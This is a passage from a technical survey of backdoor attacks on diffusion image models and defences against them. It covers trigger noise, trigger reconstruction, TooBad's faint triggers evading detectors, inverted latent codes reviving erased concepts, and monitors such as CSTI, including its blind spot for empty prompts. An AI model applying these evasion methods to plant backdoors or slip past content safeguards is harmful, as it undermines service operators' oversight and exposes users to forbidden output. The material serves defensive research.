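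It seems odd that the triggered noise scores lower than clean noise, but a calculation from the published settings, not made in the paper, suggests a reason. The random part of the triggered noise was scaled by 0.6, so it contributes only $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the variance of the values. For the histogram to look standard normal, the trigger must contribute the remaining 0.64. Nearly two thirds of the variance thus comes from a pattern that never changes, so less of the noise is random. The scores also vary less than clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.007 instead of 0.012.

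A service could also catch the trigger by keeping earlier submissions and correlating each new one with them. Two triggered arrays would have a correlation of about 0.64, whereas the correlation between two untriggered arrays of 3,072 values has a standard deviation of 0.018. The service could therefore detect the trigger the second time someone used it, even though each array looks normal by itself. An attacker would need a much weaker trigger to avoid this.

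### What knowing the direction is worth

Suppose a trigger shifts Stable Diffusion's starting noise by a vector $r$ of length 3. Spread evenly over 16,384 values, this moves each one by only 0.023, when their ordinary standard deviation is 1. The expected squared norm becomes

$$E\,\|\epsilon + r\|^2 = d + \|r\|^2 = 16{,}384 + 9$$

The squared norm has a standard deviation of 181, so the shift changes it by only 0.05 standard deviations. A norm test would therefore reject triggered noise barely more often than clean noise.

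A defender who knows $r$ can disregard every other direction and project the submitted code $x$ onto the trigger:

$$s = \frac{r \cdot x}{\|r\|}$$

For noise without a trigger, $s$ follows the standard normal distribution, whatever the direction of $r$. For triggered noise, the standard deviation is still 1 but the mean is 3, so the shift that was too small to detect from the norm is three standard deviations in $s$.

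Comparing two likelihoods leads to the same test. The defender asks whether the code is more probable under a normal distribution centred on $r$ or under the prior:

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{mean } r)}{p(x \mid \text{mean } 0)} = r \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$$

This is positive exactly when $s$ exceeds $\|r\|/2$. For a trigger of length 3, the cutoff is 1.5, and the test misclassifies 6.7% of clean codes and 6.7% of triggered ones. For a trigger of length 10, both error rates are below one in a million, even though the trigger shifts the squared norm by only 0.55 standard deviations.

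Short triggers also make seeds more dangerous. About one untampered draw in 740 lies 3 or more units from the origin in any given direction, so an attacker who knows the trigger could search for a seed that produces such noise.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A defender doesn't normally know the trigger, but someone who has downloaded the model can try to recover it from the weights. An and colleagues developed the first such method for diffusion models. It relies on how the network behaves at the first denoising step. For ordinary noise, the network's predictions average out to about zero. In a tampered model, adding the trigger moves the average prediction in the trigger's own direction. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that minimises

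$$\big\|\,E_\epsilon\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon + \tau,\, T)\big] - \lambda\tau\,\big\|$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for standard diffusion models. It then generates a batch of pictures from noise that contains $\tau$. Pictures that closely resemble each other and contain little pixel noise indicate a backdoor, since an unmodified model usually responds to the strange input with poor and varied pictures.

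An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 tampered models, and detection accuracy was 98 to 100% in every group. They also repaired tampered models by using the recovered trigger to train them to treat triggered noise like clean noise. This reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean training data left the rate close to 100%, so a company can't rely on fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own pictures to remove a backdoor.

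An and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who adds the repair objective to the attack's training. The two objectives contradicted each other, and the attacker failed to implant a backdoor. This result rules out only one strategy, and an attacker could instead choose a trigger that the search is unlikely to find.

The fixed value of $\lambda$ is another weakness, because the true relation between the trigger and the prediction differs from attack to attack. TERD, a method by Mo and colleagues, doesn't need this value. In a tampered model, the trigger changes the network's prediction error by an amount that doesn't depend on the random part of the noise. TERD therefore adds the same candidate trigger to two different random arrays and subtracts one error from the other, which cancels the unknown amount. It then adjusts the candidate to make the difference small, with a reward for length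 that stops the candidate from shrinking to zero. A second stage refines the estimate using pictures generated from the candidate.

The defender can judge the model by how far the reconstructed trigger is from zero, since it stays close to zero for a clean model. The defender can also use the reconstructed trigger to check each submitted code with the likelihood comparison described above, which for TrojDiff also accounts for the reduced random part.

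Mo and colleagues tested TERD against BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, a 2023 attack that extends BadDiffusion to other kinds of diffusion model. TERD correctly classified every model and all 50,000 noise samples in each test. In the same comparison, Elijah recognised fewer than 63% of either the clean or the tampered models for each attack, far below the accuracy An and colleagues had reported. Reconstruction took between 11 and 25 minutes on one graphics processor, and checking a noise sample took about 3 milliseconds.

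These results did not require an accurate reconstruction of the trigger. On average, the recovered BadDiffusion trigger was a distance of 21 from the true one. A picture used as a trigger shifts the noise so far that an estimate pointing only roughly in the right direction can separate triggered noise from clean noise. Triggers that shift the noise less require a much more accurate estimate.

Mo and colleagues' adaptive attack weakened the trigger by multiplying it by a factor below 1. At a factor of 0.1, TERD detected TrojDiff less reliably, but the tampered model's normal pictures also became much worse because triggered and clean noise overlapped. This tradeoff is an obstacle for the attacker, but the test changed only the trigger's strength, not its pattern.

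Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, argue that Elijah and TERD work well only on easily found triggers and on models for which the attacker altered a large share of the training images. Their method, PureDiffusion, follows the trigger through many denoising steps, whereas Elijah uses only the first. It also uses the fact that two different noise arrays with the same trigger develop towards the same picture. They report near-perfect detection and a large advantage over earlier defences, particularly for complex triggers.

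The same search can also strengthen attacks. Given a tampered model, it can find a better trigger than the one the attacker started with. This raised the success rate of existing attacks to nearly 100% and cut the training time by a factor of up to 20.

### A trigger that the search does not find

A year later, Truong and Le (2026) published *TooBad*, an attack that defeats all three reconstruction methods, including their own. They choose a trigger that already pushes an untouched model towards the target picture, so they have to change the model less. They also keep the trigger faint by letting it alter at most a fifth of the values in the noise, and none by more than 0.15.

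The table gives the detection accuracy of each defence, including results for versions of the attack with one of the two limits removed.

| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 32% | 91% | 100% |
| TooBad, changes of any size | 28% | 85% | 100% |
| TooBad, any number of changed values | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| TooBad, both limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Truong and Le designed these limits to hide the shift that such defences detect, but they did not optimise the trigger against any particular defence. The attack was therefore only partly adaptive, yet it still evaded the defences. With 5% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded in 98% of attempts on CIFAR-10, compared with 38% for VillanDiffusion. With 1% poisoned, it succeeded in 93%.

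All three defences in this comparison examine the model. A histogram of the noise would probably do no better, to judge from a calculation based on the published limits. A fifth of 3,072 values is about 614, so the trigger's length is at most

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{614} \approx 3.7$$

Even if every change had the same sign, the expected divergence from the prior would be less than 0.001, far too small to detect because clean noise averages 0.031. A defender who somehow knew the exact trigger would do much better, but the likelihood comparison would still misclassify about 3% of codes.

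The trigger's faintness is also a problem for the attacker. To produce the target only when the trigger is present, the model must in effect distinguish triggered codes from clean ones, and the two overlap for the model just as they do for the defender. No test can recognise 98% of codes shifted by 3.7 without also reacting to nearly 5% of clean ones. If the limits apply to the noise exactly as published, a model with a 98% success rate should produce the attacker's picture in about one of every twenty generations from clean noise, so a user who generated 200 pictures would see about ten near-copies of it.

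This is a mathematical bound, not a measurement. Truong and Le judged normal behaviour mainly by FID, and TooBad scored better on it than the older attacks. FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it is poor at detecting a few repeated ones.

### Watching the picture being generated

A backdoor that leaves little trace in the noise or the weights may still show itself when it takes effect. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, monitor how much the network's noise prediction changes from one denoising step to the next:

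$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big)$$

In normal generation these changes are small and regular, but they jump at certain steps when a backdoor redirects the image. The defender measures the usual range at each step on 500 clean samples and raises an alarm if the change at any monitored step exceeds that step's limit. An outside auditor can run this check without the model's weights, as long as the operator shares the noise predictions.

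The experiments covered five attacks on Stable Diffusion, all with triggers in the written prompt. Accuracy averaged 0.861, compared with 0.751 for the best existing method, and individual attacks ranged from 0.744 to 0.962. The same signal might well reveal a trigger in the starting noise, since that trigger also has to redirect the image, but the experiments didn't test this.

Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains the model to keep successive predictions similar. Strengthening this constraint made detection worse but also markedly reduced picture quality, with or without the trigger. Detection also deteriorated sharply when users changed the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, unless the defender had measured the normal range at the same setting.

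### A backdoor that needs no triggered noise

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that most noise triggers are unrealistic, because an attacker usually can't choose the starting noise on the victim's machine. In their attack, the tampered model produces the attacker's pictures from ordinary noise, but only some of the time and only when the user requests a particular class.

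The attack targets people who use the model to generate training data, such as pictures of road signs for a classifier. A tainted picture might show a different sign from the one requested, with a small coloured square on it. A classifier trained on many such pictures learns to misread real signs that have the square.

With the standard sampler, 2.7% to 28.5% of images of the chosen class were tainted, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack. The rate for other classes was at most 0.3%. The attack had little effect on FID.

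The TEMPO-Diffusion attack is designed to leave the starting noise unaltered, so no test of that noise can stop it. Aiken and colleagues therefore did not test DisDet. They also left out defences that look for repeated pictures, because the tainted pictures differ from each other. The only defence they tested was a version of Elijah adapted to this kind of model, and the attack was not trained to defeat Elijah.

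### What to check in a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a model and generates the starting noise with trusted software gains almost nothing from checking the noise. No attacker supplies it, so a long trigger will practically never appear by chance. The model could still misbehave on ordinary noise, and checking for that requires examining the model and the images it generates.

Trigger reconstruction is worth running before a model's first use because it takes minutes and finds the older, picture-like triggers, which Elijah can also remove. A negative result is weak evidence that the model is clean if the attacker may have used a faint trigger like TooBad's.

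The user should therefore also generate many pictures from each class and look through them for repeats and unexplained marks. At the lowest rate that Aiken and colleagues measured, 2.7%, the user would need about 170 pictures of the affected class for a 99% chance that at least one is tainted. The reviewer would still have to notice the tainted picture. Aiken and colleagues used a bright magenta square so that they could count tainted pictures automatically, but they expect that real attackers could use something subtler.

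A service that accepts latent codes from strangers needs to check the starting noise even if its inspection of the model found nothing. A histogram test detects crude triggers. Correlating each submission with earlier ones can reveal a strong pattern that someone reuses, and projecting the noise onto a reconstructed trigger detects weaker shifts, but only in that trigger's direction. A short trigger that the service has failed to reconstruct can evade all three checks.

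## When a harmful latent code passes as an ordinary one

Even a faint trigger shifts the starting noise slightly, and a defender who learned the direction of the shift could measure it. Other harmful latent codes have no shift to measure, because a generator can also turn noise drawn directly from the prior into an unwanted picture. Testing whether the noise fits the prior gives no grounds for rejecting these codes.

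### The share that must get through

Fix a prompt, and suppose that a share p of honest draws from the prior lead to an unwanted picture. Suppose also that a latent check refuses a share α of all honest draws, whatever they lead to. In the best case for the defender, every refusal falls on a draw that would have produced an unwanted picture. The check then removes α from p and no more:

$$P(\text{unwanted and accepted}) \ \ge\ p - \alpha$$

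If p is 1% and α is 0.1%, then out of 100,000 honest draws, 1,000 lead to unwanted pictures and the check rejects about 100 codes. At least 900 of the 1,000 unwanted draws, or 90%, therefore pass. In general, the share of unwanted draws that pass is at least $1 - \alpha/p$.

The argument applies to any statistic, and even to a test with unlimited computing power, because it doesn't depend on how the check works. A real test of the prior will do worse than the best case, because a code's length or histogram is only weakly related to what the picture shows. If the two are independent, the check rejects only 0.1% of the unwanted draws, so 999 of the 1,000 pass.

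If p, the chance that a given seed works, is 1%, an attacker who can try different seeds and see the results needs 100 tries on average. The check raises that average to at most 111. Drawing fresh noise for every picture would stop the attacker from reusing a successful code, but it would not change p.

The bound disappears when α is at least as large as p. A check could then refuse all the unwanted draws, but it would have to identify them, which in practice means starting to generate the picture and looking at what appears. The other way to avoid the bound is to change the model so that p falls.

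*Concept erasure* tries to do this by altering a trained model so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing, person or style. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods by generating pictures from random noise with prompts that named the erased object. The unmodified Stable Diffusion model drew the object in 96.1% of pictures. After erasure, the share was 26.5% for ESD, which fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept, and 18.5% for UCE, which edits the layers that connect text to image. It was 15.0% for Receler, which also trains against adversarial prompts.

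With these figures as values of p, a latent check with a 5% false-positive rate would accept at least 67% of the unwanted draws for Receler and 81% for ESD. The figures are averages, and p varies widely between objects. With Receler, it was 2% for dogs and 51% for cars. At the same false-positive rate, at least 90% of the unwanted draws for cars would pass, while the bound gives no minimum for dogs.

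### Structure that no efficient test can find

The bound applies to codes drawn honestly, while a result from cryptography concerns codes that someone constructed. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) place a watermark in the starting noise of a diffusion model. The holder of a secret key can later recognise a picture generated from that noise, but the noise looks ordinary to anyone else.

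The method relies on the symmetry of the normal distribution. The sign of a standard normal value is positive or negative with equal probability and is independent of the value's size. *Reject and Report* (2026), which builds on this watermark, describes it as drawing the sizes afresh and choosing only the signs:

$$z_i = \sigma_i\,|\epsilon_i|, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \sigma_i \in \{-1, 1\}$$

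If the signs $\sigma_i$ are fair coin flips, $z$ follows the prior exactly. The watermark instead sets the signs to a codeword of a *pseudorandom code*, an error-correcting code whose codewords look like coin flips to anyone without the key. To find the watermark, the key holder inverts the picture to recover the noise, reads its signs and passes them to a decoder that tolerates many errors. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) reports that in experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the decoder failed consistently once nearly half of the signs were wrong.

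If such a watermark is undetectable, no latent check that runs in a reasonable time can refuse watermarked codes noticeably more often than fresh draws. If a check accepted 99.9% of fresh draws but only 90% of watermarked codes, anyone could detect the watermark without the key by running the check on many codes and counting the refusals. This applies to goodness-of-fit tests, spectral checks and trained classifiers. Comparing codes with earlier submissions does not help either, because the guarantee extends to large collections of codes made with the same key.

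According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), all this depends on an unproved assumption, the sub-exponential hardness of a problem called *learning parity with noise*. The solver receives many random strings of bits, each with an extra bit that shows whether the string and a secret string both have a 1 in an odd or even number of places. Simple algebra reveals the secret if all the extra bits are correct, but no one knows a fast method when a fixed share of them are wrong, and the assumption is that none exists.

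Even if the assumption is true, a particular watermark may use parameters that are too small. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked what they call the only practical version of these codes, and tested their methods on Stable Diffusion among other models. They could detect a watermark almost every time with $2^{22}$ (about four million) operations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. A service could add their method to its latent check. The limit still holds in principle for versions with larger parameters, as long as the assumption is true.

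If the generator has not been tampered with and a classifier can recognise the unwanted content, codes that are indistinguishable from fresh draws must lead to unwanted pictures at the ordinary rate p. Suppose that fresh draws led to unwanted pictures 1% of the time and an attacker's codes did so 50% of the time. Generating pictures from both and counting the unwanted ones would be an efficient test that tells them apart. An attacker who wants a rate higher than p therefore has to use codes that at least one efficient test can recognise, even if tests of the noise alone do not.

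A tampered model is different because its weights could contain something equivalent to the key, allowing it to react to noise that looks ordinary to everyone else. The earlier calculation about overlapping distributions would not rule this out, since the watermarked codes differ from fresh draws in a way that can be detected only with the key. A defender might still notice the effect in the generated image.

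### Bringing back erased pictures

Erasure methods usually alter the connection between words and pictures. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) asked whether plausible starting noise can still produce pictures of a concept after it has been erased from a model. They tested nine methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with six to eight methods for each concept. With white-box access to the erased models, they inverted pictures of each concept to recover latent codes, then regenerated the pictures from those codes.

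The erased models reproduced the pictures well, with average peak signal-to-noise ratios of 27 to 34 decibels, which correspond to a typical pixel error of 2 to 4% of the brightness range. Automatic detectors recognised the concept in their reconstructions about as often as in those from the original model.

To judge whether the codes were plausible, Rusanovsky and colleagues computed their likelihood under the prior. They then compared the codes of erased pictures (E) with those of ordinary photographs (R), which came from the COCO collection:

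$$\text{relative distance} = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E, \text{fresh draws})}{\mathrm{EMD}(R, \text{fresh draws})}$$

EMD is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to reshape one histogram of likelihoods into another. A relative distance of 1 means the erased pictures' codes are as far from fresh draws as the ordinary photographs' codes are. Successful erasure should make the value large.

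| Concept | Relative distance, original model | Relative distance, erased models | Concept detected, erased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 | 100% |
| Church | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 | 96% |
| Parachute | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 | 94–98% |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 | 76–78% |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 | 80–86% |
| Van Gogh's style | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 | 88% |

The largest relative distance that Rusanovsky and colleagues report for this experiment is 2.49, for parachutes after erasure with ESD, although their detailed results give 2.43 for the same case. They conclude that the two groups of codes overlap considerably. Parachutes already had a relative distance of 2.17 in the original model, before any erasure, so ESD did not cause most of the distance.

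However, a high likelihood is weak evidence that a code would pass a latent check, because the likelihood depends only on the code's norm. Rusanovsky and colleagues did not run a check that accepts or rejects individual codes.

An example from Rusanovsky and colleagues allows a rough calculation. Ordinary codes of this size have a mean negative log-likelihood of about 23,248, with a standard deviation of 90.5. Inverting a church photograph with the model from which churches had been erased gave a code with a value of about 23,050, which is 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. A norm test would reject this code at a false-positive rate of 5% but accept it at 0.1%. When they cut the photograph into small patches and shuffled them, the value rose to 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the mean, and the reconstruction was poor. Inversion therefore does not produce a plausible code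 for every input.

The codes of ordinary photographs also differed from fresh draws. A strict check might therefore catch many codes that come from inversion, but only by refusing honest edits too. A low relative distance also does not mean that harmful codes are close to the prior. The value of 0.54 for nudity comes from a method called EraseDiff. In that model, the codes of ordinary photographs lay about 14 times as far from fresh draws as in the original model, which made the harmful codes seem close by comparison. Any check strict enough to stop the harmful codes there would probably refuse nearly all honest edits.

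Blocking known harmful codes would not work either. For five pictures of each concept, Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten well-separated codes that led to roughly the same picture. These reconstructions were less accurate than those from a single code, and in some cases the relative distance was higher. For Van Gogh's style, it reached 6.57 after erasure with ESD, but was already 4.89 in the original model.

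These experiments show that a model can still generate a concept that was erased from it, but they are weaker evidence of harm. Someone who inverts a photograph already has it, so recovering it from the model is useful mainly to an attacker who wants a service to host the picture under its own name or who wants to make new variations from the code.

### Which inputs defeat erasure most often

Weng and colleagues compared inverted codes with other inputs on the same three erased models. The targets were ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with 150 pictures of each from the original model. They used an object detector to count how often the erased object reappeared. In the black-box rows of the table, the attacker prepared the input on the public original model, then submitted it to the erased one.

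| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, random noise | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted code and empty prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted code and empty prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
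| Inverted code and prompt naming the object, white-box | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |

With white-box access and an empty prompt, the inverted codes brought back the erased object in more than 90% of cases for all three methods. Receler's adversarial training made it fairly robust to adversarial prompts and embeddings, but not to these codes. Naming the object in the prompt made the attack less successful against ESD and Receler, presumably because the words activated the steering that erasure had added.

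Keeping the erased weights secret gives limited protection. Latent codes from the original model worked just as well against UCE as codes from the erased model. When Weng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the stand-in for an erased version of 1.4, the erased object still appeared in 78 to 90% of pictures.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested latent codes optimised to defeat erasure, using prompts that still named the erased concept. With white-box access to each model, these codes succeeded against eight existing erasure methods in 57.5% to 97.3% of attempts, averaged over the same six concepts that Rusanovsky and colleagues used. Adversarial training helped here too, since the lowest rate was against AdvUnlearn, which includes it.

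The scoring favored the attacker. Li and colleagues generated 30 pictures for each prompt and counted a success if a detector found the concept in any of them. Their nudity detector also responded to bare feet, bellies and armpits, so some of the nudity successes may have been harmless pictures. The results therefore show how often an attacker succeeds given 30 tries, not what share of individual pictures would be harmful.

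Neither Weng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their codes against the prior, so we can't tell from these experiments how many of the codes a latent check would have stopped.

### Avoiding a concept or removing it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for these failures. After erasure, a model may *avoid* a concept, generating something else when the prompt mentions it, but still be able to draw it. Or erasure may *remove* the concept, so that pictures of it become unlikely however generation begins.

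One experiment started pictures on the original model and finished them on a model from which a concept had been erased. When the original model did the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, the concept appeared in 43% of pictures if the erasure method was UCE. After 10 steps, the share was 62%, compared with 78% when the original model did all the steps. With the most resistant method, which directly trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, the shares were 1% and 3%. With STEREO, which withstood adversarial prompts well, the share rose from 3% after 5 steps to 21% after 10.

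In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues added extra random noise at every denoising step. With ESD-x, a version of ESD that changes only the layers connecting text to image, the erased concept returned in 31% of cases, compared with 4% for ordinary prompts. Part of the increase comes from keeping the best of several runs. This method doesn't require choosing a latent code, so a check on latent codes would not have detected it.

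The methods that came closest to removal did more damage to the models' ability to generate unrelated objects. A classifier recognised such objects in 52 to 53% of pictures from the two most resistant models, compared with 70 to 75% for UCE and the versions of ESD. An owner who wants a very low p may therefore have to accept a worse generator.

### Replacing the suspicious part of the picture

Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a defence that interrupts denoising. At one chosen step, it uses the model's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each region responds to a word, to find where the erased concept is taking shape. It then replaces those regions with random noise and lets the model continue:

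$$x_t^{*} = (1 - M) \odot x_t + M \odot \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the attention exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere. The model fills the gap with something else and leaves the rest of the picture largely intact. Interrupting generation early disrupts the whole composition, while interrupting it late leaves too few steps to repair the gap.

Weng and colleagues summarise the benefit as a reduction of up to 40%, but their detailed results for the hardest case, white-box inversion with an empty prompt, are better. The share of pictures with the erased object fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE, or by 40 to 58 percentage points. These rates are still well above those for plain prompts and random noise. Results also varied by object. With ESD, trucks reappeared in 9% of pictures and cars in 63%.

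Weng and colleagues did not test IRECE against an adaptive attacker. The replacement noise is random, which helps the defender. But the mask depends on the attacker's latent code, and the defence does nothing in regions where the attention stays below the threshold. An evaluation should therefore include an attacker who tries to keep the concept out of the mask. IRECE also needs a list of concepts to look for, so it can't catch unwanted content that the owner did not anticipate.

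### Erasing more thoroughly

CeFlune, the erasure method that Li and colleagues introduce alongside their attack, first looks for the parts of the model that respond to the concept. It runs the model with a prompt that names the concept and again with an empty prompt, and records how each linear module (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights) responds over all denoising steps. It selects the modules whose two response curves are not significantly correlated. It then retrains only those modules, pushing the model's predictions away from the concept while holding other parts of the predictions steady.

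For parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method selected 6 modules, which contain about 1% of the model's parameters, and took 36 minutes. When Li and colleagues retrained the selected modules, the optimised latent codes succeeded in 43.5% of attempts, averaged over the six concepts, compared with 88.6% when they retrained the same number of randomly chosen modules.

That is the lowest rate among the nine methods compared, but a persistent attacker still succeeds nearly half the time. Erasing some concepts also damaged other content more than erasing others did. Erasing parachutes lowered the score for how well pictures match unrelated captions from 25.8 to 19.6, while erasing most other concepts lowered it far less. After Van Gogh's style was erased, detectors failed to find five other painters' styles in 23% of the pictures that should have shown them, compared with 6% before.

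This test comes closer to an adaptive attack than the one for IRECE, because the search for latent codes used the CeFlune model's own weights. However, Li and colleagues used the same attack against every method and did not redesign it for CeFlune's training objectives, so a stronger attack may exist. Someone who has the weights can also undo the erasure with more training. After 100 additional steps on Van Gogh pictures, the detector found his style in every picture the CeFlune model generated. AdvUnlearn resisted the same training much better, with the style still absent from 72.5% of pictures.

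### Reading the model while it draws

A service can also leave the model unchanged and stop a generation that is heading towards forbidden content. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) does this using a calculation that most text-to-image models already perform. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference. The paper's method, CSTI, records how the network's internal activations differ between the two at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. It reduces each channel to two averages and gives them to a linear classifier, which computes a risk score $s$.

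The threshold comes from the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of $n$ harmless examples that played no part in training the classifier:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

The service stops the generation if this value is at most α. This works like a latent check's p-value, except that the score reflects what the model has begun to draw. Refusals can therefore concentrate on unwanted pictures, and the service can reasonably refuse as many requests as there are unwanted ones, which makes the $p - \alpha$ bound much less of an obstacle.

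With the threshold set to refuse 5% of harmless prompts, CSTI detected an average of 92.4% to 95.8% of unsafe prompts, depending on which of five generators it monitored. Its lowest detection rate on any single collection of prompts was 78%. Stopping at step 15 saved 61% to 72% of the generation time. After the classifier was given 200 examples of harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden ones, its false-positive rate on such prompts was 5.3% for one generator and 8.3% for another.

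These tests used existing collections of prompts, some of them adversarial. Li and colleagues did not test CSTI against manipulated latent codes or against an attacker who knew about it. CSTI's design gives it a blind spot for such codes when the prompt is empty. In Stable Diffusion, the prediction without a prompt is the prediction for an empty prompt, so if the user submits an empty prompt, the two predictions are identical and their difference is zero whatever the noise contains. Inverted codes were also most successful against erasure when the prompt was empty.

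A service that accepts latent codes would do better to monitor the image as it forms. Li and colleagues describe several existing methods for this. IGD classifies the noise that the network predicts, and FlowGuard converts the unfinished latent into a rough image that an ordinary visual classifier can check. In the comparison on unsafe prompts, IGD detected 76% to 91% on average at the same false-positive rate. It still has a signal to use when the prompt is empty, but its performance on manipulated codes is unknown.

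### Checking the finished picture

A classifier that examines the finished picture can detect forbidden content whether it came from a prompt, an embedding, a manipulated latent code or ordinary random noise that happened to produce it. But the service has to complete every generation before the classifier can check it. In the CSTI timings, a full picture took 2.7 seconds with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 62 seconds with Z-Image, a newer model, while stopping early took 0.8 and 23 seconds, respectively.

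The erasure experiments indirectly support this check. Li and colleagues counted an optimised code as a success only when a detector found the erased concept in the finished picture. A service that ran the same detector with the same settings would have blocked all of those pictures. The same is true of the reappearances that Weng and colleagues counted with their object detector.

But those attackers had no reason to avoid the detector, and neither study tested an attacker who did. An adaptive attacker would look for a picture that people recognise as forbidden content but the classifier misses. A service that uses a publicly available classifier should assume that the attacker has a copy to practise on. Whoever sets the detector must also choose between missing more forbidden pictures and refusing more harmless ones. A nudity detector that reacts to bare feet misses little, but it would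 refuse many ordinary holiday pictures.

Suppose the classifier misses 10% of unwanted pictures from honest draws. If p is 1%, the share of requests that end in an unwanted picture falls to 0.1%, whereas a latent check with α at 0.1% cannot reduce it below 0.9%. Someone who keeps trying would still succeed after about 1,000 requests on average, but would be refused about nine times first. A service that counts refusals for each account could intervene well before then.

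## Moving a latent code back to the prior or drawing it afresh

A service that distrusts a latent code can move it to a nearby code that fits the prior, or discard it and draw a new one, instead of refusing the request. Honest users then always get a picture, though perhaps not the one their code would have produced. The mildest corrections barely change an honest user's code, but they also leave an attacker the most freedom.

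### Clipping the coordinates

Clipping replaces every coordinate outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range:

$$z_i' = \max\big(-c,\ \min(c,\ z_i)\big)$$

If the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, the service sets $c = 1$ and never alters an honest code. A normal prior has no natural limit. With 16,384 coordinates, clipping at 3 changes about 44 values of an honest code, and clipping at 2 changes about 745.

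Clipping repairs a code that has a few enormous values. It leaves unchanged the zero vector and a code whose coordinates all equal 1, although the prior would practically never produce either. It also doesn't stop a deliberate attack. For GANs with a uniform prior, Pasquini and colleagues clipped the code to the permitted range during their search. The forged codes still passed the statistical tests, and with 512 coordinates the CIFAR-10 generator reproduced the targets about as accurately as its counterpart with a normal prior. A randomised form of clipping made no substantial difference.

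*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the BigGAN generator, uses a method related to clipping to make better pictures. It redraws every coordinate of the latent code whose magnitude exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold improves individual pictures but makes the collection less varied, so a service that clips hard enough to constrain an attacker also limits what other users can make.

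### Rescaling to the typical length

Almost all draws from a standard normal prior lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. A service can move any code other than zero onto that sphere by changing its length and keeping its direction:

$$z' = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

Suppose a code has 512 coordinates and a norm of 30. The target radius is $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, so the service multiplies every coordinate by $22.6/30 \approx 0.754$. A coordinate of 2.00 becomes 1.51. The squared norm falls from 900, which is 12 standard deviations above the mean for genuine draws, to 512. The code now passes any norm test, but the ratios between its coordinates are unchanged.

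Rescaling has little effect on honest users. It typically changes the length of a genuine draw by about 3% for 512 coordinates and by about half a percent for Stable Diffusion's 16,384. It may also help people whose codes have drifted. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) varied the norm of Stable Diffusion's starting noise and found that picture quality fell as the norm moved away from 128.

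In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) searched the same sphere in a face generator's latent space for sharp faces that match a blurry photograph. By rewarding high density under the prior, the usual penalty would have pulled the codes towards the zero vector, which is atypical of the prior.

But the sphere leaves 511 of the 512 dimensions free, so a constant vector or a sorted array still passes. Optimising the submitted code with the penalty that Hwang and colleagues tried on their checkerboard would be a more thorough repair, though it would also alter honest editors' codes. That penalty worked about 50 times faster than the method of Tang and colleagues.

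### Searching inside the allowed set

An attacker who knows that the service applies a fixed projection $P$ can include it in the search:

$$\min_z\ d\big(x^*,\ G(P(z))\big)$$

The projection is in effect one more layer of the generator. For clipping and rescaling, the attacker can also submit the projected code directly, because these projections don't change a code already in the allowed set.

Menon and colleagues showed that such a search is practical, though they used it for a benign purpose. In each of 100 steps, they moved the code along the gradient and then put it back on the sphere. Each picture took about five seconds on one graphics processor.

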